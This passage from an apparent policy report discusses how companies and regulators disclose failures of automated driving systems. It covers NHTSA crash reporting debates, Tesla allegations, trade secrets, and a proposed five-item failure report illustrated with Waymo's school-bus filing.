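Companies also publish information that no regulator has requested. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) proposed that each model come with a short document listing its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups and conditions. AI companies now publish longer documents, called system cards, with many of their main models. Public incident databases collect failures from many companies, but they rely heavily on press reports, so they over-represent failures that are visible, recent or strange.

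When a company chooses which statistics to publish, outsiders may be unable to check them. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleges serious statistical problems in Tesla's safety data. The letter also cites former employees who labelled video from Tesla's cars and said they repeatedly saw failures, including a crash into a concrete wall and a failure to avoid a construction zone. These are allegations, and no one can calculate a failure rate from what the employees remember. But their accounts suggest that a developer's video archive can contain far more evidence about rare situations than its published figures do.

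### Arguments over fuller disclosure

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory incident reports remain essential to NHTSA's work. Mandatory reporting also matters for rare failures, because one company may see a strange situation only once, while several companies' reports together could reveal a pattern. A city or hospital could also use such reports to check whether a system has failed in conditions like its own before allowing its use.

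Developers object that raw counts mislead. Marsh (2026), head of the company Robo Shepherd, complains in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that the order's definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. One example is another driver hitting a robotaxi at a red light. NHTSA gives a similar warning about its own data. These objections are a reason to publish mileage and written accounts alongside the counts, since both make the counts easier to interpret.

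Developers also want to protect trade secrets. This objection has some merit for training data, since a detailed description could help a competitor. It is weaker for mileage, which California already requires developers to report, and for descriptions of crashes, which Tesla's competitors had left at least partly public.

Reporting rules can penalise companies for looking for failures. A developer that searches its logs carefully will find more failures to report than one that waits for complaints. Regulators could reduce this effect by asking companies how they learned of each failure, and by treating failures that a company found itself more leniently than those it missed or concealed.

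### What a useful report would contain

Five items would let an outsider judge whether a failure came from an unfamiliar situation and whether it is likely to happen again. Waymo's filing on school buses, one of the more informative public documents, contains about half of them:

| Item | What the developer would state | Waymo's school-bus filing |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What the system met, what it did, and whether it was within its design domain | Describes the situation and the error |
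| Exposure | How often the system met that situation, including the times it coped | Gives 12 citations but no number of buses |
| Training coverage | Roughly how many similar cases were in the training and test data | Nothing |
| Fix | Whether the developer changed the data, a rule, a threshold or the conditions of use | Describes the changed priority, and mentions other improvements without details |
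| Evidence that the fix worked | Failures and encounters before and after the change | Reports successful validation without results |

Training coverage is the hardest item to disclose. The developer has to decide which cases count as similar, and training examples of a stopped school bus in daylight may not help a model much with one in heavy rain. But a rough range would often be enough, and would reveal little to competitors. If the training data had no similar cases, it probably has a gap, but if it had 50,000, the developer should look for another cause.

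A clean record after a fix is stronger evidence that the fix worked if the system has met the problem situation many times. Suppose a company's cars passed 2% of the stopped school buses they met before an update. If they then meet 150 buses without a violation, the true rate could still be about 2%, by the rule of three. If they meet 3,000 without one, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March would be true in both cases.
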